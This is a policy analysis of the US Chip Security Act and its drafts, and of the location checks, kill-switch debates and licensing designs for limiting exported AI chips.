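Senator Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

The bill would have given Commerce a year to study additional, stronger measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip is doing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described an early draft as leaving performance throttling to a later study. The bill never mentions throttling, but that reading is fair because modifying a chip's functionality could mean slowing it down, switching it off or disabling one feature.

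If Commerce had found a mechanism appropriate, the bill would have required it to make that mechanism mandatory within two years of finishing the study. Commerce could therefore have required a throttle on exported chips without another vote in Congress.

Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version, and its drafts became milder. In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed on-site audits, or certifications by American companies, as alternatives to an electronic location check. Another draft, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published at the end of August, extended the deadline from 180 days to a year.

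The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act with support from both parties on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Super Micro smuggling charges, announced a week before the vote, had given the bill new urgency.

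Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from Cotton's bill in several ways that matter for a compute cap:

| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way to check for diversion, including audits |
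| Study of changing how smuggled chips function | Required | No longer listed |
| Study of verifying workloads | Required | No longer listed |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Commerce is under no instruction to require them |

The last row comes from a list of things that the June text does not direct Commerce to do. The list includes requiring any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) It also includes requiring location verification that involves physical changes to the hardware.

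This is weaker than a ban. The text doesn't order Commerce to require kill switches, but it doesn't expressly forbid Commerce from requiring them either. It leaves the department's other export-control powers intact and lets it consider any method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A future administration might argue that this includes a throttle. Chipmakers would reply that Congress singled out kill switches because it did not want them, and they would probably have the stronger argument.

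The first requirement has also become less demanding. The committee's March version called for reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). In the June text, the requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with recommendations Commerce itself will have made to Congress.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic", which means they need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the inspection date has time to move evidence beforehand.

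If the June text became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to impose the first requirement and until the end of 2028 to finish its first study of improvements. It would then have up to two more years to require any of them. By the end of 2030, an accelerator sold today would be near or past the end of its useful life for frontier training.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, assuming Congress provides the money. The estimate doesn't include what chipmakers would spend.

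### Its place in the defence bill

Supporters want to pass the act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add three export-control measures to that bill, calling the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*).

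On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the combined defence package was due within days. The Chip Security Act is still a proposal until Congress publishes that package and votes on it, and negotiators could change the June wording.

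The AI Overwatch Act, the main one of the three bills, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blocking sales to buyers the United States doesn't trust requires no mechanism on the chip.

### Location checks in practice

An electronic location check relies on the limited speed of signals. A trusted server at a known site sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the message has to go both ways, so

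maximum distance = (200,000 km/s × reply time) / 2

A reply after one millisecond shows that the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, provided that chip sent it. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because a congested network could also cause the delay.

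Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from mainland China, but not always from neighbouring Malaysia, and not enough to identify a particular building.

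NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for US export audits. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

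NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from all manufacturers, so 100,000 is about 0.5%. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the new requirement. NVIDIA will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

NVIDIA sets the requirement as a commercial condition for some of its customers and can change it. The requirement also doesn't limit how much a correctly located chip computes. A neocloud could pass every location check while renting 10,000 accelerators to a developer whose training run exceeds a treaty's threshold.

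### What the chipmakers have said

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could implement the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

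They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. Foster also has an interest in showing that the bill is practical. But less than three weeks later, NVIDIA made location verification compulsory for some of its customers, which makes Foster's account easier to believe. The "potentially infeasible" objection was always hard to sustain because the bill accepts audits as an alternative. The "untested" objection is more reasonable, since a tool that works with cooperative customers might not work against smugglers.

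NVIDIA has been much firmer about remote control. In August 2025, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. NVIDIA argued that no secret backdoor is good, and that such features would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities.

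The argument is strongest against hidden access. The licensing schemes that researchers have proposed would be public, and buyers would know about them in advance. But a flaw in a documented off-switch could be just as damaging as a flaw in a secret one.

### Objections to remote limits

The first worry is that a remote limit gives attackers a new target. If a chip stops when it receives a signed command, someone who stole the signing key could stop every chip that accepts that key. If a chip instead stops when its licence expires, a thief could use the stolen key to keep chips running in breach of the cap, but not to stop other people's chips. To stop those, the attacker would have to block new licences, perhaps by disabling the authority that issues them. Expiring licences are therefore safer for owners if the key is stolen, but they make owners dependent on the licensing service.

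Another objection is that whoever controls the licences gains power over everyone who needs them. A government able to refuse to renew another country's licences could threaten that country's hospitals, banks and armed forces in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. Even a government that never intended to do this would have trouble proving its intentions.

This suspicion has already affected trade. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking on exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors and published its statement against kill switches a few days later.

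The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of American chips, because it wants its own manufacturers to grow. Even so, the Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, and American lawmakers' discussion of tracking was enough for the regulator to question a product already on sale. An actual off-switch would give foreign customers a stronger reason to look for another supplier.

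The June text addresses this commercial risk by requiring Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year and allowing the department to waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. A waiver would protect sales, but it could also weaken the rules just as unrestricted foreign chips became common.

A remote limit could also stop chips by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A licensing authority could make a similar mistake, such as issuing invalid licences or letting its service fail, and every chip that depended on it could stop within the same few days.

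### Sharing control and surviving failures

Several governments could control the licences together. Cryptographers can design a signature that requires the cooperation of any *k* members of a group of *n*. That would stop one government from issuing licences to itself, but it also determines how many governments can block a licence:

members needed to block = *n* − *k* + 1

In a group of five governments, the possibilities include:

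| Approvals required | Governments that can issue a licence together | Governments that can block one together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five governments had to approve a licence, any one of them could shut down the other four's chips. If two approvals were enough, four governments would have to refuse to cause a shutdown, but any two allies could keep each other's chips running in violation of the treaty. Requiring three approvals is a compromise, though a country with only one reliable ally in the group might still find it too risky. Joint control would spread power over licences more widely, but governments would still have to agree on how much of that power each would accept the others having.

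Manufacturers could address fears of hidden access by publishing the circuits and firmware that check licences, so that foreign experts could look for backdoors themselves. The experts would also need evidence that the finished chips matched the published design, which the random teardowns Petrie proposes could provide. Neither measure would reassure a government that objects to the publicly known off-switch.

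Longer licences can protect owners against accidental outages, but they can also delay the authority when it wants to stop a chip. Suppose each licence lasts seven days and chips renew theirs every day. A chip then always has at least six days left, so it can keep running through a six-day outage. But the authority could need up to seven days to stop it. In seven days, the 10,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier example could complete about a quarter of its 29-day run to 10^25 FLOP. A 30-day licence would outlast almost any network failure, but it would also last for the entire run.

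A chip could also slow down when its licence expires instead of stopping. That would help owners who lost their licences through no fault of their own, but only if the slowdown were mild. A cut to half speed would keep most services going, but it would also let a violator finish a training run in twice the time. A cut to 1% would be almost as disruptive as switching the chip off.

Together, the replies deal reasonably well with secrecy and accidents. Leverage is a harder problem, because a limit that no outside authority could use against an owner would not enforce anything.

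### Heim's case for restraint

Compute governance researcher Lennart Heim argued on his website in 2024 for tempering enthusiasm about hardware-enabled mechanisms. He does not think being able to build a mechanism into a chip is reason enough to do it, and he wants advocates to state what each one is for and why software or existing controls could not do the same job.

Location checks pass this test fairly well. They are meant to detect smuggling, and sales records alone cannot show where a chip goes after a dishonest buyer takes delivery. Software on existing chips may be enough for these checks, though, and the June text does not require new circuits.

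A compute cap built into the chip is harder to justify. A cloud company that cooperates with its regulator can already use billing records and usage data to identify customers running very large jobs. A government can refuse to export chips to buyers it regards as hostile. The remaining cases are buyers that a government is willing to supply but does not trust without supervision, and rival countries that already own large numbers of chips and want to limit one another by treaty.

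The treaty case is the strongest argument for putting the limit in hardware, because rivals have little reason to accept each other's software or records. But it requires the most tamper resistance, since the owner may be a state. Heim's test doesn't rule out such a mechanism, but it suggests that designers should start with the treaty and work out which claims inspectors could not check any other way.

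### Why an owner would want the limit

Thermal protection spread without a treaty because chip owners benefited from it, and tracking can benefit them too. According to Newsroom America, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence to let customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. A company with thousands of expensive GPUs also has good reason to want to know where they are. The June text adds another possible benefit, since Commerce would recommend whether countries could receive chips under more flexible export rules if those chips included security mechanisms. The original bill included a similar hope that shipments to allies could become larger and simpler. A foreign cloud company might gladly accept location checks in return for more GPUs.

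A compute cap is much harder to make attractive to an owner. Its main benefit would be the assurance that competitors were under the same limit, which has value only if nearly all of them are.

The Chip Security Act applies only to exports, so it would not create that kind of mutual restraint, and it was not meant to. The June text expressly exempts chips in the United States, where many of the largest training runs take place. If a later government extended the framework from tracking to compute caps, foreign owners would face a limit that their American competitors did not.
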